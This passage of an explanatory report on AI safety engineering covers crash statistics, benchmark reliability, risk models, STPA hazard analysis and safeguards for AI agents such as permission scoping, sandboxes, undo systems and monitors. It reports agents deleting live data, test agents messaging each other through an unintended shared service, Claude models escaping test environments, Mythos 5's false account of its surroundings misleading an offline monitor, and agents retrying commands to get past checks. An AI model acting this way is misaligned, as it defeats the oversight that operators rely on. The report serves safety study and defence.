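The longer record of 271 million miles could come closer to an answer, since the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes over that distance. But the rule of three, which requires zero fatal crashes, no longer applies. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The human figures also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. If Waymo had been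 in just two fatal crashes over the full distance, the 95% upper limit would be 0.023 per million miles, about the same as the human rate.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so other companies' crash rates are unknown. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that human drivers would probably have reported, but without the mileage nobody can say whether that was a lot. Crash rates also leave out accidents without a collision. Waymo cars that stalled during a blackout in San Francisco delayed an ambulance but hit nothing, so the blackout barely affects Waymo's crash record.

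### Why a high average can hide accidents

Developers usually describe a language model's reliability with an average score on a set of test questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a score can leave out. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question several times.

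The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a group of question variants only if a model was consistently right across all the variants and repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Yet given several tries, they could solve every group at least once, so their failures reflected inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving groups at least once and solving them consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

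These rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary work, because the test was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong and so contains far more traps. The test also consists of single questions answered without tools, whereas an agent takes many steps, which give it more chances to go wrong but sometimes let it notice and correct a mistake. If errors are independent and never corrected, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time.

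An average also counts all errors equally. Suppose the water company has 1,000 pumping stations, five of which run only in heavy rain. One agent deletes the settings for those five and correctly keeps the rest, so it scores 99.5%. A second agent handles the five storm stations correctly but wrongly marks ten ordinary stations for a human check, so it scores 99%. The second agent's errors waste an hour of somebody's time, while the first agent's errors flood the river in the next storm. Asking the first agent again wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake.

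A more useful test would report the worst results as well as the average, and list irreversible errors separately. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. For someone planning to have a model read gauges from photographs, that finding matters more than the overall score.

### Estimating accidents that have not happened yet

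Some accidents are too rare or too new to appear in incident records or tests. Risk modelling is an attempt to estimate the risk they pose. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as building scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to the harm, and then estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is, using data where they exist and expert judgement where they don't. A model's test scores are only one input, because they measure what the model can do, not what will happen when a company uses it.

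For the water company, a very simple model might use these numbers:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cleans up the database | 12 times a year | The company's schedule |
| It deletes a storm station's settings | At most 0.5% of clean-ups | No failures in 600 simulated clean-ups, by the rule of three |
| Nobody notices before the next heavy rain | 10% to 50% | Experts' judgement |

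Multiplying the three numbers gives at most 0.006 to 0.03 floods a year, or one every 33 to 167 years, a rate the company might well accept.

The main objection is that such numbers seem more precise than they are. The range covers only the uncertainties that somebody thought to include. If the simulated database contained no storm stations, the 0.5% is meaningless. An agent that deleted a storm station's settings in one clean-up out of five would cause between one flood every four years and more than one a year. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead when the steps are connected. For example, staff may be least likely to notice a deletion when they are busy preparing for storms.

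An estimate of risk can look exact and still be badly wrong, as the Space Shuttle showed. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 flights, among engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

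Estimating accident risk is harder for AI in some ways. Touzet and colleagues point out that there is little historical data, that outsiders often have no access to the models, and that developers cannot work out a model's behaviour from its design as engineers can with a bridge. Experts who have never seen a certain kind of accident may all overlook the same step, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper recommends questioning experts in a structured way that checks how accurate their past estimates were, giving explicit ranges, and updating the estimates after every test and incident. These measures should help, but experts can't easily build a track record of estimating events that have never happened.

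A company that lets an agent work on a live database without writing down a risk estimate has still judged the risk to be small enough. A written estimate lets other people find the weak step. In the example, they would soon ask what the 600 simulated clean-ups contained. Risk models are therefore more useful for comparing options and deciding what to test next than for proving that a disaster is extremely unlikely.

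Touzet and colleagues compared five older industries, including nuclear power and aviation. In all five, engineers estimate the probability of many kinds of failure but also set fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. The water company could likewise require that no agent be able to delete a storm station's settings, regardless of the model's estimate of one flood in 167 years.

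## Finding hazards before a system is used

The water company could have forbidden its agent to delete a storm station's settings only if someone had already realised that deleting them was dangerous. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for such dangers. Engineers prefer to do it early, while the design is still cheap to change.

### From broken parts to dangerous commands

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, work out how each could fail and what would happen next, and record this in a table. For a battery site, one row might note that the battery overheats if a cooling fan stops. The engineers can then rank the failures and their effects by severity.

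A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards. Engineers ask what could cause the event, then what could cause each of those causes, and join the branches with AND or OR. For example, a hospital loses power if the mains supply fails AND its generator does not start. The generator does not start if its starter battery is flat OR its tank is empty. If the engineers know how often each basic failure happens, they can calculate how often the hospital will lose power. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nuclear and aviation industries combine fault trees with event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial failure.

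Both methods suit hardware that wears out or breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that these methods miss accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. In one example, a car rental company installed anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington state, the devices disabled the cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. No part had failed, so a table of failures would probably not have included the problem.

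The PocketOS deletion was similar, because the token was valid and the hosting company's interface carried out the command correctly. An engineer could add "the agent chooses the wrong command" to the table, but that row would cover almost any accident, so it would not help anyone foresee the next one.

Fault trees also depend on knowing which failures are independent. If two controllers fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, they will fail together once in a million uses. If both run on the same AI model and misread the same data, they could fail together about once in 1,000 uses. Even for hardware, the estimates can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery manufacturer that expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

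System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of Leveson's view of safety as a problem of control. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, model who controls what, and ask when each command would be dangerous. The method suits AI because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

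| Method | What goes in | What comes out | AI accidents it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of components | Failures and their effects | Every component works as designed |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event and its possible causes | Combinations of causes, with probabilities if data exist | Nobody thought of the cause, or supposedly independent parts share a false belief |
| STPA | Unacceptable losses and a model of who controls what | Dangerous commands, the reasons for them, and requirements | Harm spreads physically, as fire does, or through a connection missing from the model |

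STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is, so it cannot replace the other two. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a study of an AI system that predicts how leaking gas spreads, describes STPA as a complement to the traditional methods.

### An AI agent that runs a region's batteries

Suppose an AI agent controls 40 battery sites on a regional grid. Each site stores 10 megawatt-hours and can deliver 5 megawatts, so together they can supply 200 megawatts for two hours. The agent charges the batteries when electricity is cheap and discharges them when it is expensive. If the region's largest power station fails, other stations can make up the loss for five minutes. The batteries then have to supply 200 megawatts for half an hour while a standby station starts, so the region always needs 100 megawatt-hours in reserve.

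An STPA begins with the losses that nobody is willing to accept:

- L1: people die or suffer injury
- L2: customers lose power
- L3: equipment, property or the environment suffers damage

The analysts then name the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough:

- H1: supply and demand differ by more than the grid can tolerate (L1, L2, L3)
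- H2: outside an emergency, the batteries hold less than 100 megawatt-hours (L1, L2)
- H3: a power line carries more than its rated load (L2, L3)
- H4: a battery is hotter or fuller than its design allows (L1, L3)

A low reserve is a hazard even on an evening when every power station works and nobody is harmed, because the grid operator can't choose when a station fails. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "sensor failure" at this stage, because that narrows the search too early. The analysts also reverse each hazard to get a constraint. H2 becomes a rule that the batteries must hold at least 100 megawatt-hours outside an emergency.

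The next step is the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Here it has four levels, with the highest authority at the top:

| Controller | Commands it gives | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Company managers | Reserve policy, staffing and approval of new agent versions, to the control room | Reports from the control room |
| Control-room operator | Operating limits and suspension, to the agent | The agent's plan, alarms and the batteries' total charge, from a data server |
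| AI agent | Charge, discharge or hold, each with a power and a duration, to the sites | Prices, demand forecasts and each site's charge, from the same data server |
| Site controller (fixed rules) | Current, cooling and emergency disconnection, to the battery | Temperature, voltage and charge |

Drawing this structure shows that the operator supervises the agent using information from the same server the agent relies on, so one false reading could mislead both.

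The analysts now go through the commands and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas call provably complete. The types may be complete, but the analysts can still overlook particular cases. For the command to discharge, they might find these:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent orders no discharge after the largest power station fails | H1 |
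| Wrongly given | The agent orders a discharge outside an emergency when only the reserve is left | H2 |
| Mistimed | The agent orders the discharge more than five minutes after the station fails | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The agent orders ten minutes of discharge, although the standby station needs half an hour | H1 |

Each entry describes the real state of the grid, not what the agent believes. In the last step, the analysts look for reasons the agent might give a dangerous command. Its hardware might fail, its way of making decisions might be flawed, someone might give it a bad instruction, or it might have a false belief about the batteries. The analysts also have to consider safe commands that the equipment carries out wrongly.

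Wrong charge readings could lead the agent to sell the reserve. In one scenario, all the batteries are full at 5.30 pm when a network fault stops 16 sites from reporting their charge, although they still receive commands. The data server fills such gaps by repeating the last reading. The agent then orders half an hour of full discharge at 5.30, 6.00, 6.30 and 7.00 pm.

| Time | Energy actually stored | Energy shown to the agent and operator |
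|---|---|---|
| 5.30 pm | 400 MWh | 400 MWh |
| 6.30 pm | 200 MWh | 280 MWh |
| 7.00 pm | 100 MWh | 220 MWh |
| 7.30 pm | 0 MWh | 160 MWh |

The order at 7 pm is the unsafe control action because the batteries hold only the reserve by then. They are empty by 7.30 pm, but the screens still show more than the required reserve. If the largest power station fails at 7.45 pm, the region will be 200 megawatts short once the other stations can no longer cover the loss, and the operator will have to disconnect customers.

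Reversing the unsafe control action gives the first requirement, that the agent must not order a discharge that would leave less than 100 megawatt-hours except in an emergency. The 7 pm order would have appeared to comply, because the agent's data showed 220 megawatt-hours, and the order was projected to leave 120. The analysts therefore also need to require that, when planning ordinary sales, the agent count a site as empty if it has not confirmed its charge in the last ten minutes. At 6.30 pm the agent would then have counted only the 120 megawatt-hours at the other 24 sites. Another half-hour of sales would have reduced that to 60, so the agent would have had to stop selling. The company would have left up to 100 megawatt-hours unsold that evening, but the reserve would have been safe.

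An ordinary program can enforce both requirements, so they do not depend on the agent's judgement. Engineers can test them in a simulation by freezing the readings from 16 sites. They also have to check the new rule for side effects. If all 40 sites stopped reporting during an emergency and the agent still applied the rule, it might withhold the discharge when the grid needed it.

An FMEA of the same system would probably include the network link, but an engineer who knew that the server fills gaps in the readings might rate a link failure as harmless. A fault tree would show the problem only if someone thought of old readings as a possible cause. In STPA, analysts ask which false belief could lead to the command, which makes this cause easier to find, although they still have to think of it themselves.

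STPA is less useful for H4. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control structure does not usually show how close components are to each other or how fire spreads between them. The battery company would also need an FMEA of the cooling system and a fire engineer to decide how far apart the batteries should be.

### Trials at Google and on three AI systems

Google has published the most about using STPA on large software systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites the company's 2021 account of a pilot study in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is Google's own judgement, made in hindsight, but one major outage could cost the company far more than the engineers' time.

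In a 2024 article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Google's engineers said each analysis takes weeks of work and reported finding hundreds of scenarios. They also used STPA's terms to explain a 2021 outage that closely resembles the battery example. An automated system reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its share. It received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could intervene, but nobody received notice. Google's engineers had closely studied the rule for setting quotas but had paid less attention to the usage figures it used. They have since found the same imbalance in other systems.

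A smaller analysis can be useful too. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a staff training programme on generative AI. Three people met for about an hour a week over four months, for a total of about 50 hours of work. According to the presentation, the result was accurate but not exhaustive. A basic STPA can therefore take little time, though an analysis of an AI agent may need more than 50 hours.

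In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied the method to three AI systems and drew nine control diagrams.

| System | How they gathered information | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| A linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies | A meeting with the developers, and a published paper | The data team chooses the wrong clinical measurements |
| A learning system that adjusts insulin doses | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | The pump releases too little insulin |
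| Image generators that artists use for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Developers set a safety filter that lets harmful images through |

The sepsis system was meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital required them to use it, it would in effect control their decisions. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the control structure for each context of use. They also found that retraining or wider use can change what an AI system does after its safeguards are in place, a danger that traditional STPA does not usually consider.

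The study shows that engineers can apply the method to quite different kinds of AI and that most steps need only modest changes. It does not show how many accidents the analyses would prevent. The lead author carried out the analyses, and the team checked the hazards against other research and with experts, but not against later accidents.

Evidence that STPA works better than older methods is also limited. In 2018 Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison, STPA had found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. One of the main rivals is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers deviations such as "no flow" in each part of a plant. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) is more cautious about how STPA compares with HAZOP, writing that there have been very few scientific comparisons and that the published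 ones have weaknesses, including STPA teams with little experience of the method.

Leveson also describes a fertiliser plant where experienced engineers carried out a HAZOP before the plant opened. They listed 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. A long list of findings, such as Google's hundreds of scenarios, therefore doesn't prove that an analysis is complete.

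STPA also requires skill, and Google wants to train more experts so that it can use the method more widely. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of the company's engineers explain that Google is adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. A small company that connects an agent to its database will probably not employ anyone who has done such an analysis.

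### Safety cases and their critics

Hazard analysis produces a list of dangers and requirements, but someone still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. In several industries, the company must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

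Mylius shows how the results of an STPA can provide the structure. The case starts with the claim that the system is safe to use, and then divides this into claims about each loss, each hazard and each unsafe control action. For the batteries, one branch might look like this:

- **Claim:** outside an emergency, the agent cannot reduce the reserve below 100 megawatt-hours.
- **Argument:** a separate program blocks any order that would do so, and counts sites without recent readings as empty.
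- **Evidence:** the program's code, and tests in which engineers froze the readings from different numbers of sites.

The argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claim. Without it, a reader would know that the tests went well but not whether they covered the conditions that matter. The company can also use the structure to find what to revise when something changes. If it replaced the data server, for example, it would know to recheck this branch.

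Safety cases have become popular in frontier AI, the field of the most capable general-purpose models, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name from established industries but left out much of the practice. Their main criticism is that researchers mostly consider a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Engineers in established industries start a safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests.

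They also found a published example that supported a claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that confirms a decision someone has already made.

The criticism about timing is persuasive, because a safety case that covered only release tests might never mention a training decision such as Anthropic's omission of the tasks that rewarded giving up on impossible problems. The comparison with aircraft has limits, though, because AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect behaviour. A safety case for an AI model therefore has to rely more on testing than one for an aircraft does, even if it covers the model's whole life.

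Established practice has failed too. Leveson cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan. It found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about AI companies and thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. They are right, but a company that has already announced a release date has a strong reason to write its safety case badly.

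A safety case can't cover hazards that nobody has identified. Mylius found in 2025 that the frontier AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method of hazard analysis. Campos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. The companies may have used such methods without publishing them, but outsiders couldn't check.

### Systems with too many uses to list

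The battery agent has one job, whereas a language model may write software in one company and answer patients' questions in another. The model's developer can't list every use, and nobody can diagram its reasoning as an engineer could diagram a braking system. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer writes in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) that the leading AI companies have benchmarks instead of the years of failure data that older industries have. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the steps of STPA clearly match the parts of a traditional system but have to be reinterpreted when the controller is a trained neural network.

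One option is to analyse each deployment separately. People can use image generators for almost anything, and Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They therefore limited their analysis to making and publishing a storyboard, where people control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish.

Analysts can set useful safety requirements without knowing a model's inner structure, because a requirement can work even if they don't foresee why the model might violate it. Few analysts would have guessed that Mythos 5 would treat the year 2026 as a sign that its environment was simulated. But a requirement to keep the exercise off the public internet, if the testers had enforced and checked it, would have prevented the harm regardless of the model's reasoning.

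Analysing one deployment at a time still leaves gaps, because a control structure includes only the connections that somebody knows about. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to work separately, but they used a shared software service to post messages to each other. An analyst who drew only the intended connections would have missed this. Asking what the agents could write to, and who else could read it, might have revealed it.

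Analyzing each deployment separately can miss the risk that comes from many deployments sharing one model. Someone who can see all the deployments, such as the developer or a regulator, would have to study this risk.

An analysis can also become outdated when the developer releases a new model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement that the system detect when a model has become more capable or autonomous than its safeguards were designed for, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This requirement is hard to meet because someone has to measure the change in capability or autonomy. At a minimum, a company could repeat the relevant parts of its analysis before it accepts a new version.

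Hazard analysis works best for an agent with a defined job and control over equipment or important records. If such an agent could cause serious harm, a few weeks of analysis is justified. Analysis works less well for a general assistant on someone's computer, because nobody knows what the user will ask for next. It then makes more sense to analyse the assistant's access than its tasks. At PocketOS, mismatched credentials led an agent to delete a storage volume. Nobody there could have predicted that sequence, but the hosting company's interface offered a delete command, and an analyst could have asked when that command would be dangerous, even without knowing why an agent might send it.

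## Safeguards that prevent an error or limit its damage

The water company could have stopped the accident at several points. It could have given the agent access only to a copy of the database. It could also have set the database to keep deleted settings for a month, or to block their deletion. Every such safeguard costs money, takes time or reduces the useful work an agent can do, and researchers have recently begun to measure these effects.

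### Access limits

A company applies least privilege by working out what a task needs, giving the agent an account or token that allows only that, and withdrawing it when the task is done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task, that companies using agents require fresh authorisation for anything outside that task, and that cloud platforms supply isolated places to run the agents.

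Many companies give an agent every permission that an employee in the same job might need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared this approach with granting only the permissions each task needs. It used tasks from an invented company with six departments and weighted each permission by how dangerous it was. Limits based on the job removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions the task needed raised this to 84.4%.

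But the small model also withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, which missed Noyan's target of under 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 11%, but it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. The 84.4% figure also slightly overstates the model's success, because it counts permissions that the model was wrong to remove.

Strict limits make agents slower and less successful even when the task is possible. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with full control of the machine and then under a strict policy that allowed only a short list of websites, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost.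 The policy made seven of the tasks impossible.

Removing administrator rights accounted for about 15 of the 18 points that one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost on the benchmark. The benchmark lets agents use the machine without restriction, so the loss would probably be smaller at a company whose normal work rarely needs such rights.

Making a permission conditional can work better than removing it. *SkillScope* (2026) tested this on skills, add-on packages that teach an agent a particular job. Conditional permissions reduced the number of actions that used more access than necessary from 279 to 31. All 249 legitimate tasks still worked, because the agent could use the extra access when a task called for it. Deleting the excessive actions broke many of the tasks.

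Access limits can't prevent mistakes an agent makes within its permissions. An agent whose job is to delete the settings of closed stations can still delete the wrong settings. Telling agents to choose the least powerful tool that can do the job is also unreliable. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

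### Separating test systems from live ones

If an agent works on a copy, its mistakes damage only the copy. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of how much this matters in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline tests, each including the hazard reported as the cause, such as a test database shared with the live website. For nearly every test, they also made a matching version without the hazard. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of runs without it.

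The second figure is low partly because the researchers tried to make the harm impossible once the hazard was gone. The first is more informative because it shows that current models still make these mistakes when their environment allows it. In a reconstruction of the Replit accident, the models deleted the live records in about half of the runs. In six runs of the same test in two commercial coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, the agents asked for permission and deleted nothing.

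Of the 72 original incidents that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The most common cause was an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder.

A separate test system costs money to build and keep up to date, and any customer data in it needs protection too. The separation fails if somebody leaves a connection open, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration as its only defence. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task can be solved. They should also tell the model "you should not access the internet" instead of "you do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong.

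These changes had a cost as well. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### Delayed and reversible actions

A delay gives people time to notice and cancel a mistake. At the water company, the storm began two days after the deletion. A 48-hour delay like Railway's would have ended at about the same time, so it would have helped only if somebody had checked the list of pending deletions before then.

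Undoing an action is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody saved its complete earlier state.
- The person or agent who made the change can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

An email fails the third condition as soon as someone reads it. The paper sorts 536 tools that agents can use and puts 115 of them, about a fifth, in the least recoverable class. These labels are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, only half of the ratings stayed the same, and most of those that changed became more pessimistic.

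Restoring an old copy can also do harm by erasing whatever a colleague has written since. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a merging program kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved if they overlapped.

A filesystem can make more mistakes reversible by holding an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one built after a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, though people may be more likely to report a loss they can't repair. The filesystem also shows the agent what each command changed. Agents found and undid hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The success rate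 on 112 routine tasks stayed at 99%.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system in which a separate model, rather than the agent, decides whether to keep a command's changes. Caper saves a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command there without network access. The separate model then reads a short report of what changed and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. In one test, a command meant to update a database also dropped three tables. The report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command.

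| | No safeguard | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with hidden damage: harm done | 71.6% | 7.8% |
| Harmless versions of the same tasks: command blocked | – | 1.0% |
| Broader set of 682 tasks: harm done | 19.7% | 6.7% |
| Broader set: completed without harm | 57.4% | 48.6% |

The model blocked much more selectively when it was given the report of the effects. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. Caper's main drawback in the broader set was that agents more often declined the task or stopped to ask. Approval typically took about three seconds, and running the command in the sandbox added about half a second if the system allowed it.

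Neither system can recall information that has left the computer. Zhong and colleagues' filesystem did no better than no safeguard on the broader set of tasks (21.2% harmed), which Wu and colleagues attribute to leaked credentials. *Parallax* (2026) recommends taking a snapshot before every destructive action and, because snapshots have this limit, having a person approve any irreversible action that affects an outside system.

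Most designs for long-running agents have no undo mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

### Limits enforced outside the model

A separate program can check each action against a fixed rule, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted recipients. If the water company's database had accepted at most five deletions a day, the agent could have removed no more than five storm stations before the next morning. But with the same limit, deleting 500 stations that really had closed would take 100 days.

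Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of safeguard on their rebuilt incidents. They also tried variations designed to get past some of them. These are the totals for all five models:

| Safeguard | Runs with harm | Runs with harm when the test was varied |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or warning labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools, such as narrow credentials, permitted lists and caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
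| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The rows cover different incidents, so comparing them is not a fair way to rank the safeguards. The second row does show a weakness common to many checks, which recognise a forbidden action by its form. An agent with no bad intentions can get past such a check if its first command fails and it tries another that does the same thing. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in their reports, where filters blocked one way of deleting a file but left others open. It is safer to block the effect itself, for example by having the database refuse to delete any station in service.

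Requiring confirmation prevented all the harm, but the simulated user was always attentive and approved only what the task had asked for, unlike the testers in Anthropic's test, who approved most of the dangerous commands. Confirmation also lowered the completion rate. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard.

Sandboxes, which restrict the files and networks a program can reach, also fail when they block too much. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked ordinary software tests. The coding tool would then offer to run the command again without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, some users turned the sandbox off altogether.

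A well-placed warning is easy to add, but nothing forces the model to follow it. Wang and colleagues took the tests that each model failed most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of runs, and added a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did harm in 1 of 40 runs, but the worst of the other models still did so in 62%. Repeating the rule in the user's request left the rate at 67% to 80%. A company can write such a note only for a hazard it already knows about, and removing that hazard would usually be better.

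### Runtime assurance

Engineers can let a capable but unpredictable controller run equipment if a simple one is ready to take over. This arrangement, called runtime assurance, has four parts: the capable controller, a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly verified, a monitor that checks whether the equipment is still within a safe range, and a switch between the two controllers. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Some F-16 fighter jets use the same idea with a human as the capable controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software rolls it upright, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot.

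The simple controller has to take over while it still has time to act. For a quantity that must not fall too low:

takeover level = lowest safe level + (fastest possible fall × time needed to respond)

Suppose an AI system schedules the pumps for a town's 400-cubic-metre water tank. The taps lose pressure below 80 cubic metres, firefighters can push demand up to 300 cubic metres an hour, and the pumps need 20 minutes to start. The tank could lose 100 cubic metres in that time, so a simple controller must start the pumps at 180 cubic metres or above. The AI system can run the pumps on any schedule above that level, and nobody has to understand how it makes its decisions.

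This safeguard prevents the AI system from using part of the range. If the pumps took an hour to start, the takeover level would be 380 cubic metres, leaving the AI system almost no range to control. The engineers also need to set a higher level for handing control back, such as 300 cubic metres in the first example. Otherwise, control could keep switching back and forth around the takeover level.

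Runtime assurance fails if the monitor relies on the same faulty sensor as the AI system, or if the engineers underestimate how fast things can go wrong. It is also hard to apply to office work such as tidying a database, because a short formula can't cover every safe action the way a range can define a safe water level. Engineers can enforce a few clear limits on such work, but have to rely on monitoring for the rest.

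### Monitors that block and monitors that report

A live monitor checks each action before it takes effect and can block it. An offline monitor reads the records afterwards, so it can only shorten an accident or help prevent the next one.

Claude Code's auto mode monitors an agent as it works. According to Anthropic, it sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower second check reduces this to 0.4%, or about four mistaken blocks per 1,000 actions. The agent usually responds to such a block by trying another approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it must stop and ask a person.

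In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes does not permit overwriting their history. Anthropic reports that auto mode did stop other actions inside the company, including commands that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors.

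Anthropic also tested in retrospect whether its monitors would have caught the Claude models that broke into real organisations. The live monitors that it built after the incidents, specifically to detect attempts to leave a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably. That is encouraging, but the company already knew what they had to catch. Auto mode and the offline monitor had more general purposes, and their results varied widely:

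| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote that it had done harm |

The offline monitor could read the models' reasoning, and it accepted Mythos 5's false account of its surroundings. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions. Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, though, because in the research model's case the reasoning contained the only evidence that the monitor flagged. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version flags something.

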